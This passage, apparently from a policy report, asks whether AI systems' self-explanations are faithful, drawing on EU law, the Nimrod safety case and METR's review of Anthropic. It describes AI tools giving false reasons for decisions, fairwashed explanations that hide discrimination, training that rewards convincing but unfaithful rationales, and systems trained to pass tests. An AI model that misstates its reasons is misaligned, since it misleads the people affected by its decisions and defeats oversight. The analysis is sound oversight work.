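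Marta has a right to an explanation from the bank, not the software company. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a deployer such as the bank must explain a decision based on an AI system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty covers most Annex III systems. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover both the AI system's role in reaching the decision and the decision's main elements.

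The tool's sentence omits the AI's role. The bank has to add that a tool made a recommendation and that a loan officer decided, and presumably how much the recommendation counted. The main elements of the decision depend largely on what the loan officer did. If she followed the tool, Marta's recent move was the main element, and the explanation is wrong. If she applied the 35 percent limit herself and would have refused the loan whatever the tool recommended, the debts were the main element, and the sentence correctly explains the bank's decision even though it is wrong about why the tool made its recommendation.

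BEUC (2026), the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action. The tool's explanation does not meet BEUC's standard in Marta's case, because it would lead her to challenge the bank's view of her debts and never mention her address.

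### When the duties apply

The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, Articles 11 to 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The postponed uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 or 86, or of Annex IV.

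Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. On its face, Article 86 has therefore given people a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, the date that the Austrian ministry gave in a separate manual for consumers before the amendment. But under another provision, if a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

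Every credit tool in use today is in that position. Read literally, the provision means that no bank owes Marta an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and that a bank that keeps using an unchanged tool would not owe her one even after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. No court appears to have decided whether the limit on older systems covers Article 86.

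### Who checks compliance

Nobody outside the software company has to examine the loan tool before banks use it. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for every Annex III use except biometrics, meaning the provider itself checks that its system complies. Biometric systems may use internal control only if the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess products) must examine them.

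Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body reviews the company's quality management and technical documentation. It may require further tests, and must run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model. An assessor with these powers could repeat the experiment with Marta's address. The Commission may extend this procedure to other Annex III uses, but until it does, the company that sells the rationale feature decides whether its own evidence for the feature is good enough.

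A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside the loan tool could make its explanations less faithful without changing the accuracy of its recommendations. If the first assessment covered only accuracy, the provider might not notice that anything relevant had changed.

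National authorities can investigate a system after it is on the market. The 2026 amendment gives this task to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when a provider builds a system on its own general-purpose model. There are exceptions for regulated products and for some systems that banks provide themselves. If the loan tool came from the company that developed its underlying model, the AI Office could order the company to give it access to the tool and explain it, require the company to keep data, and appoint independent experts.

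The company itself must provide the explanations here. A company that copied the tool's rationale into its reply would risk a fine from the AI Office if the rationale were incorrect or misleading.

Independent testing has a larger role for the general-purpose models that such tools run on. The Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. After release, they also give outside evaluators access to the model, including any chains of thought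 it produces.

These evaluators look for severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so their results would not show whether a loan tool's reasons are faithful. But the arrangement gives people outside the company both the chains of thought and access to the model that produced them, so they can test one against the other. Marta's bank cannot do this if it has only a stored sentence. The Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models itself, request information and impose sanctions, according to a guide to the Act from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

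### Medical devices

The Act applies directly to many medical devices, alongside the EU's 2017 medical device regulations. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Under the device regulations, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally requires assessment by an outside organization called a notified body. The software that recommends an antibiotic would therefore normally need this assessment. The FDA might exempt it because a doctor can review the basis of its recommendation, but European law has no equivalent exemption.

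The notified body will assess compliance with the AI Act as part of the device assessment. The manufacturer must also provide a clinical evaluation, based on evidence of the device's safety and performance in patients. A study of doctors who used the software with its rationales could contribute to this evaluation, but a collection of well-written rationales could not, because it contains no information about patient outcomes or whether the doctors made better decisions.

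The 2026 amendment could reduce the overlap between the two laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It may then limit the Act's duties on documentation, logs, information and oversight. Device law already requires documentation and instructions for use, but it does not specifically require a manufacturer to help doctors interpret individual AI outputs, so that part of Article 13 should be harder to treat as duplication.

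The amendment also excludes AI from the definition of a safety component if companies use it only for user assistance or convenience that does not affect safety. A module that translates menus could plausibly qualify. But AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, so a manufacturer would have a weak argument that a separate module telling doctors why to prescribe nitrofurantoin is only user assistance. A false explanation from that module could lead a doctor to accept the wrong drug.

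Patients gain little from Article 86. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency but not medical devices in general. So the woman with the bladder infection would have no right under Article 86 to learn why the software recommended her antibiotic.

### Vehicles

For vehicles, the Act works mostly through other laws. Annex I puts vehicle type approval in its Section B, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products there. None of the five duties in the table is among them. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the laws for these products will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. When the Commission writes new technical rules under the vehicle laws, it must take the Act's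 requirements for high-risk systems into account. (The amendment moved machinery to Section B as well, so a factory robot will follow the same route.)

A manufacturer of driverless cars therefore gains nothing under the AI Act by presenting its vehicle's explanations as compliance with Article 13. The type-approval rules, including the UN regulation once it is in force, determine what the manufacturer must show, and they do not yet require the vehicle to produce explanations. If the Commission adapts Article 13 for vehicles, it will have to decide who is the equivalent of the deployer. A family that owns a car probably could not interpret technical output that a robotaxi company could.

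The amendment lets member states allow tests on real roads to check whether AI in Section B products meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. A country could use such a trial to compare a vehicle's explanations with its behaviour before any rule on explanations exists.

### Does the law require the reasons actually applied?

The AI Act does not use the word "faithful" or any similar word. The clearest statement on whether an explanation must be true to the process comes from a judgment on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU's highest court issued on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

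A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency. She failed even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had given her neither this information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked what the company had to do in practice.

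The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German privacy publication. Publishing the algorithm would not be enough, because few customers could understand it.

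The words "actually applied" exclude an invented account, however sensible it sounds. In Marta's case, the tool's rationale describes comparing repayments with a limit, a procedure the tool did not apply. The Court also suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The engineers' experiment provides this information, since it shows that the tool would have recommended approval if Marta had lived at her address for three years. The bank could tell her this in one sentence, which would be as easy to read as the rationale and far more useful to her.

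The suggested form also helps protect trade secrets, because the effect of one changed item reveals little about the rest of the model. Companies often resist explaining a score by claiming that its workings are a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that in such a dispute, the company must give the information to an authority or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests. The bank can also find the effect of a change without the software company's help, by entering an altered application.

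The judgment interprets the GDPR and does not directly decide what Article 86 requires. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a loan officer made the decision about Marta. She might still have the right, because the Court ruled in an earlier case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 would then add little for her, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has argued that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason.

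Where Article 86 does apply, a court could read it as requiring an explanation of the AI system's logic or only of its role in the decision. The right has the same purpose as the GDPR right, enabling people to contest decisions, and "the main elements of the decision taken" most naturally refers to what actually decided the matter. But Article 86 mentions the system's "role", not its logic, and lawmakers who knew the GDPR's wording chose different wording. A bank might satisfy the narrower reading by stating truthfully that an AI tool recommended refusal and that the loan officer followed it. That reading would not help a bank that went on to give a false reason, because what the bank says should be accurate even if the law allows it to say little about the tool's logic.

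### The case for accepting self-explanations

Companies can reasonably argue that rationales are the best available way to meet transparency duties. People like Marta need something they can read, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court treated intelligibility as part of the legal requirement. A table of 4,000 model weights would be faithful in a sense, but useless to her. But a readable explanation does not have to come from the model's account of itself. The bank can find out by experiment that the address mattered and have a language model put the result in plain words. Marta would then get an explanation she can read, and the bank would have a record to support it.

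Rationales are also specific to the applicant. A leaflet saying that the bank considers income, debts and stability of residence would apply to everyone, while the tool's sentence is about Marta's own repayments. This detail can be valuable even if the sentence misstates the cause. If the tool had written that she earned €1,400 a month, she would have discovered an error in her data and could have had it corrected. That is a good reason to show her the facts the tool received, but the bank can copy those from her application without asking the tool for its reasons. A false reason that mentions her own figures may do more harm than a vague leaflet, because she is more likely to act on it.

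Cost is a better argument for relying on a system's own rationales, rather than experiments, for some systems than for others. A rationale comes with every recommendation at almost no extra cost, so the bank can explain all its refusals and not just those that people contest. Experiments cost more, but not much more for a loan tool. If the application form has 20 items and a run costs 2 cents, changing each item once costs 40 cents. Sometimes no single change is enough, for instance if Marta's debts and her address are each sufficient for a refusal. The bank would then have to change two items at once, and testing all 190 pairs (20 × 19/2) would cost €3.80. The bank can afford that for a loan of several thousand euros. Experiments would be harder for a system that reads long documents or watches video, where it isn't obvious what counts as one item. A provider could test a sample of such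 cases and tell deployers how often the explanations failed.

The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation, and Article 13 requires only "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". A provider can fairly conclude that the law permits rationales, but not that it accepts them without evidence. Whichever method the provider chooses, the documentation must demonstrate compliance and the instructions must be correct. Supporters of rationales could reply that no system is perfectly faithful, and that lawmakers cannot have intended to ban every imperfect method. That is probably right, but a provider can still report an imperfect method's error rate honestly.

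One argument for accepting an AI system's own explanation compares the system with a person. When a loan officer or civil servant refuses an application, the law accepts that person's written reasons without examining their brain. People misremember their motives, hide them and sometimes do not know them, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

One answer is that a human statement of reasons is partly a commitment. If the bank tells Marta that its limit is 35 percent, she can pay off enough debt to get below it and apply again. The bank must then approve the loan or admit to another reason. She can also point to a neighbour who got a loan at 40 percent. The tool's sentence doesn't create this commitment by itself, since the tool may cite a limit of 35 percent today and 45 percent tomorrow. But the bank can adopt the limit as its own policy and take responsibility for the reason.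 The tool's rationale would then be a draft of the bank's statement, like a letter that a junior employee drafts for a manager to sign.

Adopting the reason works only if the bank applies it to everyone. Suppose 1,000 applicants have repayments above the limit of 35 percent of income. The tool recommends approving the 700 who have lived at their address for years and refusing the 300 who moved recently, and the bank follows it. The bank truthfully tells each of the 300 that their repayments exceed the limit, although it lent to 700 others who also exceeded it. If many recent movers are immigrants, these statements could conceal discrimination. An investigator could not detect it from any single statement, because each is true. They would have to compare the refusals with the approvals, or rerun the applications with different address histories.

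Officials give pretexts too, but investigators can check their accounts by questioning them, reading emails and interviewing colleagues. In Tempe, investigators checked the Uber supervisor's account against video and streaming records. Questioning a model afterwards is less useful, because it only produces another rationale.

However, a bank can rerun a model on the same application with one fact changed, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. Nobody can test a loan officer this way, though she may be sincere when she insists that Marta's address did not influence her. The rerun takes a few seconds, provided that the bank has kept the application and the version of the model.

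## When safety paperwork replaces safety work: the Nimrod aircraft

Under the EU AI Act, the company that sells a loan tool usually decides for itself whether its documentation is good enough. An outside reviewer could catch weak documents, but would have to read them to do so. In Britain, an outside adviser approved the safety case for the Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, without reading the reports it was based on. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

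### The fire and the safety case

The aircraft, XV230 of the Royal Air Force (RAF), had just refuelled in flight when the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw it explode. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after two years' work.

According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct in the lower fuselage. Manufacturers had created the danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. That part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

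Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

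BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company implied that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team accepted the work during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon", as Haddon-Cave (2017) put it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

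The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. It then had to classify the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

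QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The day after the review appeared, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He believed the exercise was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule used for the delivery robot, 30 years without a fire of this kind shows only that the fleet would probably have fewer than one every ten years. That estimate also assumes that conditions stayed the same, but the aircraft were ageing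 and flying more missions. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

The assumption that the aircraft was already safe also turned the task into collecting documents to support that belief. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the review called the work "archaeological", a search for old design data instead of a fresh analysis. The RAF crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best took no part in the work, and few of them knew that the safety case existed.

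### How compliance theatre works

Compliance theatre means producing documents that look like compliance but do not reduce risk. In the Nimrod case it developed in four steps:

1. A rule requires a document. An official can check much more easily that a safety case exists than that an aircraft is safe.
2. Someone pays an author to reach a conclusion. The ministry had ordered a safety case for an aircraft it was already flying and wanted to keep flying. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted.
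3. The reviewer lacks the time, knowledge or independence to object. QinetiQ was independent on paper, but someone who has not read a report cannot disagree with it.
4. People judge the text by its appearance. Haddon-Cave describes safety cases padded to justify an invoice and give them a "thud factor". He also cites a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes or colours in its diagram.

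This can happen without anyone lying, although Haddon-Cave did find deliberate concealment. The ministry's team could trust BAE Systems' expertise and QinetiQ's signature, and QinetiQ could assume that the two organisations responsible for the aircraft had done their work. The safety case was arguably worse than none, because it gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards.

An audit does not necessarily help. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

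### Do safety cases invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she uses "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe. She objects in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that such an argument can always be made, whether the system is safe or not. People who set out to prove safety will focus on evidence for it and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. This confirmation bias can affect honest, competent engineers.

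Leveson would therefore not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe. She prefers analyses that start from an accident and look for ways it could happen. Her team studied an American missile defence system and found so many ways it could launch a missile by mistake that deployment and testing stopped for six months.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil and gas, answered Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is an important problem, but says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He points out that detailed rules have a similar weakness, since a company can follow every rule and still be unsafe. He considers the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed example of the method. He also cites a 2003 review of research, which found that writing a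 safety case had led some companies to examine their operations systematically for the first time.

Other defenders concede more. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without such bias. But an engineer in the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* saw no sign of systematic bias, and knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both safety-case rules and civil aviation rules.

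In his investigation of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave called the fundamental failure one of leadership, and he recommended keeping safety cases. Leveson overstates his findings when she says in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write safety cases in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would not begin by assuming the aircraft was safe. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement.

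Leveson is right about the bias, though a determined reviewer can counteract it, as Wilkinson says. His defence depends on having such a reviewer, and the Nimrod had none. *The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 summary of the dispute, argues that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Rationales from an AI system make that review harder.

### When text costs almost nothing

The Nimrod reports were at least visibly incomplete. A careful reader would have found hazards marked "Open", many with only a vague recommendation of further work. BAE Systems left these gaps because analysing a hazard takes an engineer's time. A language model can write a confident paragraph about every hazard in a few minutes, which would leave no gap to alert the reader.

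An AI system's rationales can hide a gap in a safety case in the same way. Suppose the company with the delivery robots has never tested whether they brake for pedestrians or for painted lines. An assessor will ask about that part of the safety case if it is blank, but may not notice that the test is missing if it contains a million sentences like "slowing for a pedestrian near the kerb".

Nobody could read all the sentences either. If 200 robots each work ten hours a day and write one 12-word sentence a minute, they produce 120,000 sentences, or 1.44 million words, a day. Reading one day's output at 240 words a minute would take 100 hours.

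Reading a random sample reduces the work but can miss rare faults. If one sentence in 1,000 reveals a dangerous reason for braking, a sample of 300 sentences has a 26 percent chance of including such a sentence. The company could use another language model to check every sentence, but this too would test only plausibility.

### Choosing the explanation that looks best

Before language models wrote their own reasons, researchers studied how a company might mislead people about an unfair model by manipulating its explanations. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that this was feasible. Its method, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate the original model's decisions. It scores the lists on both fairness and accuracy, so a company can pick one that matches the model well but looks fairer.

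In an invented example, a lender's model decides on 500 applicants from each of two groups. It approves 400 from the first group (80 percent) and 250 from the second (50 percent), a gap of 30 percentage points. The lender finds a simple rule that gives the same answer for 900 of the 1,000 applicants. For the other 100, the rule refuses 50 people from the first group whom the model approved, and approves 50 from the second whom the model refused. The rule therefore approves 70 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, which hides two-thirds of the gap even though the rule matches 90 percent of the model's decisions.

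Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such rules can also rationalise unfair decisions about people who were not in the original data, and that the manipulation carries over to other models. They concluded that the manipulation would be hard to detect in practice, and proposed measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that match the model well. In the lender's case, rules that match 90 percent of decisions could in principle show gaps from 10 to 50 points, so a rule showing a 10-point gap is weak evidence of how fair the model is.

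A company can mislead people without inventing a rule. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant, "If your income were double, you would have received the loan", without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. The statement may well be true, and an intervention test that doubled the applicant's income would then confirm it. Only a test that changed the applicant's group would expose the discrimination.

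### Training for convincing reasons

Fairwashing requires someone to choose a misleading explanation, but training a language model can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer has graders compare pairs of rationales and trains the model to write more like the ones they prefer. The graders usually cannot see what caused the model's output, so they reward the rationales they find convincing.

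Suppose a loan tool like the one that rejected Marta refuses 1,000 applicants. All of them have high debts, but the debts caused only 900 of the refusals, and a recent change of address caused the other 100. A model that always reports the true cause will seem less convincing for those 100, because moving house sounds like a poor reason to refuse a loan. A model that always cites debts will get better grades. Its explanations are faithful for 90 percent of the refusals, which would look respectable in a safety case, but they are wrong for all 100 of the refusals whose real cause the regulator would want to know about.

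Rewarding convincing rationales does no harm when they are also faithful, as they often are. But a faithful rationale is less convincing when the system's true reason is embarrassing or strange, which is also when the system is most likely to have a fault.

Training can make explanations more assured without making them reliable, as it did with the two Qwen models in *Would this change your answer?*, although that study did not reward persuasiveness. (Training driving models for consistency carries a similar risk.)

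Like the doctor reading about nitrofurantoin, graders can check the stated facts but not the claim about the cause. This weakens any argument a developer could make that graders will penalise false reasons.

### What a poor explanation can still reveal

The best argument for collecting rationales anyway is that even a weak one can expose a fault that would otherwise stay hidden. BAE Systems marked H73 "Open" without analysing it properly, but that word was probably the most useful thing the company wrote about the hazard. The delivery robot's sentence "slowing for the painted line" could be useful in the same way.

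A hypothetical example shows why such an admission deserves more attention than a reassuring sentence. A system makes 100,000 decisions, 1,000 of them for a bad reason. Its rationales reveal the bad reason in 200 of those 1,000 cases and wrongly suggest one in 99 of the other 99,000.

| What the rationale suggests | Decisions | Made for a bad reason | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad reason | 299 | 200 | 67% |
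| Nothing wrong | 99,701 | 800 | 0.8% |

Before reading the rationales, an engineer would estimate a 1 percent chance that any decision was made for a bad reason. A rationale that suggests a fault raises that estimate to 67 percent, but a reassuring one lowers it only to 0.8 percent. The rationales can therefore help engineers find problems to investigate, but they can be almost useless as proof of safety.

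The developer has to preserve this advantage. If it treats awkward rationales as errors and trains the model to stop writing them, the 200 warnings may disappear while the 1,000 bad decisions remain.

The argument also wrongly assumes that the only alternative to a weak explanation is no explanation. For the Nimrod, the alternative was for someone to look at a very hot duct close to a possible fuel leak and ask what would happen if fuel reached the duct. An explanation that replaces such an inspection, or gives people an excuse to postpone it, can do more harm than having no explanation.

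### Signs that an outsider can observe

A regulator can learn a lot from how a company has used its rationales. If engineers use them to find faults, there will be records of a strange sentence in a rationale, the test it prompted and the resulting change to the software. A company that has stored millions of rationales but cannot name one that led it to investigate anything has probably collected them only as paperwork.

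Reported problems in a safety case are often a good sign. Yu and colleagues judged a third of Alpamayo 1.5's sentences unreliable, so a self-driving car company that reports none is more likely to have selected its examples, or not checked them, than to have solved the problem. What a company does with the problems it finds also matters. BAE Systems recorded its open hazards but did not tell the meeting how many there were.

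The regulator can also check the reviewer's records, which should show how many hours the reviewer spent, which cases they reran and what they objected to. If a reviewer approved 120,000 sentences in an afternoon without asking a question, the approval is not evidence that the sentences are accurate. The regulator can also ask the people who operate and repair the system whether they have ever used the rationales, since hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew about its safety case.

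A small experiment would test whether reviewers can spot false rationales. Engineers would first use intervention tests to find 50 rationales that give a false cause and 450 that give the true one, then mix them and ask the reviewers to reject the false ones. If the reviewers reject 5 of the 50 false rationales and 45 of the 450 true ones, they have rejected 10 percent of each, so their approval is no evidence that a rationale is faithful.

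## What the cases share and what corroboration regulators could require

The rules on driverless vehicles, medical software and high-risk AI share a gap. None of them expressly requires anyone to test whether a system's stated reason caused its output. The table compares what a stated reason would prove in each case and who could find out that it was false. (People wrote the Nimrod reports, but the ministry relied on them much as a regulator might rely on rationales.)

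| Case | What the explanation would prove | Who relies on it | Independent record | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle under EU rules | Why the vehicle acted, if the recorder's "reason" field contains a sentence | Approval authority, accident investigator | Time stamps and software version, but no camera images | The authority or a testing body |
| NVIDIA's Alpamayo | That the model plans its path for good reasons | Developers writing a safety case | Camera images, planned path and a model anyone can download | Outside researchers, if they choose to |
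| US software exempt from device review | The basis of a recommendation | The doctor | The patient's record and the clinical guideline | The doctor |
| Loan tool under the EU AI Act | Why the bank refused a loan | Loan officer, applicant | The application and, if the bank keeps it, the model version | Usually the provider itself |
| Nimrod | That the aircraft was safe | The Ministry of Defence | The aircraft and the people who flew and repaired it | QinetiQ, which did not read the reports |

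Investigators and researchers caught false explanations by using evidence that the person or AI system being checked had not written. The Tempe investigators used video and streaming records, and the researchers who tested Alpamayo used edited camera images. The studies of clinicians showed that careful reading is a much weaker check.

The person who relies on an explanation is also rarely the one best able to check it. A doctor has the patient's record but cannot rerun the software with one fact deleted. The developer can rerun it but wants the explanation to be accepted. An applicant like Marta has only the sentence the bank sends her.

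### Seven kinds of corroboration

**Preserved inputs and outputs.** The company keeps what the system received, what it produced, the exact version and any random settings. These records make reruns possible but require storage and involve some loss of privacy. If each of 200 delivery robots records 2.5 megabytes of video a second for ten hours a day, the fleet produces 18 terabytes daily. If each robot brakes hard 20 times a day, keeping only the 30 seconds around each event cuts that to 300 gigabytes. But a robot that should have braked and didn't would leave no clip, so the company also needs clips from random moments.

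One form of corroboration is to check whether the system did what its rationale describes. This requires no reruns, but it cannot show that the reason caused the action, and even people disagree about what counts as a match. When Yu and colleagues collected hazardous driving scenes, their second annotator agreed with the first on 14 of 18 comparisons. Automatic checks also involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed mismatches. With one small model as the judge, waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm increased the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 percent but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent.

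**Intervention tests on the input** give the most direct evidence about a stated reason. Engineers should change both the cited cause and details absent from the rationale, since only the second kind of change can reveal an omitted cause such as Marta's address. The tests are easy to run on a loan form and harder to run on video, where an edit can leave traces that affect the result. They also miss any cause that the engineers do not think of changing.

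Regulators could require intervention tests, in which testers edit a model's chain of thought to see whether the text influences its actions, as researchers did with Alpamayo. The tests require access to the steps between text and action, which a company that rents its model from another developer may not have. A pass is also ambiguous, because if the text influences a car's actions, false text will influence them too.

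If outsiders predict a system's behavior better after reading its explanations, the explanations carry some information on average, but the improvement is weak evidence about any one of them. The regulator should also ask how much another model's explanations improve the predictions, because that improvement may be nearly as large.

**Repeated runs.** Running the same case 20 times shows whether the system gives a stable reason, but takes 20 times as much computation. If the reason changes between runs, any single rationale is weaker evidence. Stability proves little, because a system can repeat the same mistake. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) drew six explanations per scene from driving models and treated scenes where all six agreed as giving no information about whether the explanation was correct.

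A company that updates its model monthly would have to repeat the tests every month, and would be tempted to call most updates minor. The regulator could avoid disputes over which updates are minor by listing in advance the changes that require retesting, such as any change to the model, its instructions or its sensors. It should also keep some test cases secret, or the company may end up training its system to pass them.

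All seven are more credible if someone other than the company does the work. That person needs access to the system and no stake in the result, and both are hard to arrange.

### An outside review of Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR examined a company's evidence rather than a model's explanations of itself, but the review shows what an outside investigator can discover and what obstacles it can face.

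METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report made a difference. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk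 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An assessor can also accept a conclusion but reject the evidence offered for it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed, partly on evidence from outside the report, that the risk in question was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. A regulator should therefore ask an assessor whether the company's evidence supports the claim, as well as whether the claim is probably true.

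Readers of the November assessment could not check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the team could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

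METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that, except where noted, nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions. Regulators could require such a statement from every assessor. It would take only a few sentences, and readers would know how much they are taking on trust.

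*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists expertise and independence among Anthropic's criteria for evaluators. Independence rules out, for example, holding equity in the company. But an evaluator without equity can still depend on the company for access, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR (2026) reports that, for a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR signed off on the final text. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be accommodating, even if METR resisted it. A legal right of access would remove that reason.

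For its November assessment, METR relied on interviews and the company's records, which may have been enough to estimate a rate of progress. It did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. Someone assessing an AI system's rationales would have to run the system, because records of past outputs cannot show what it would have done if one fact had been different.

### What a mismatch is worth

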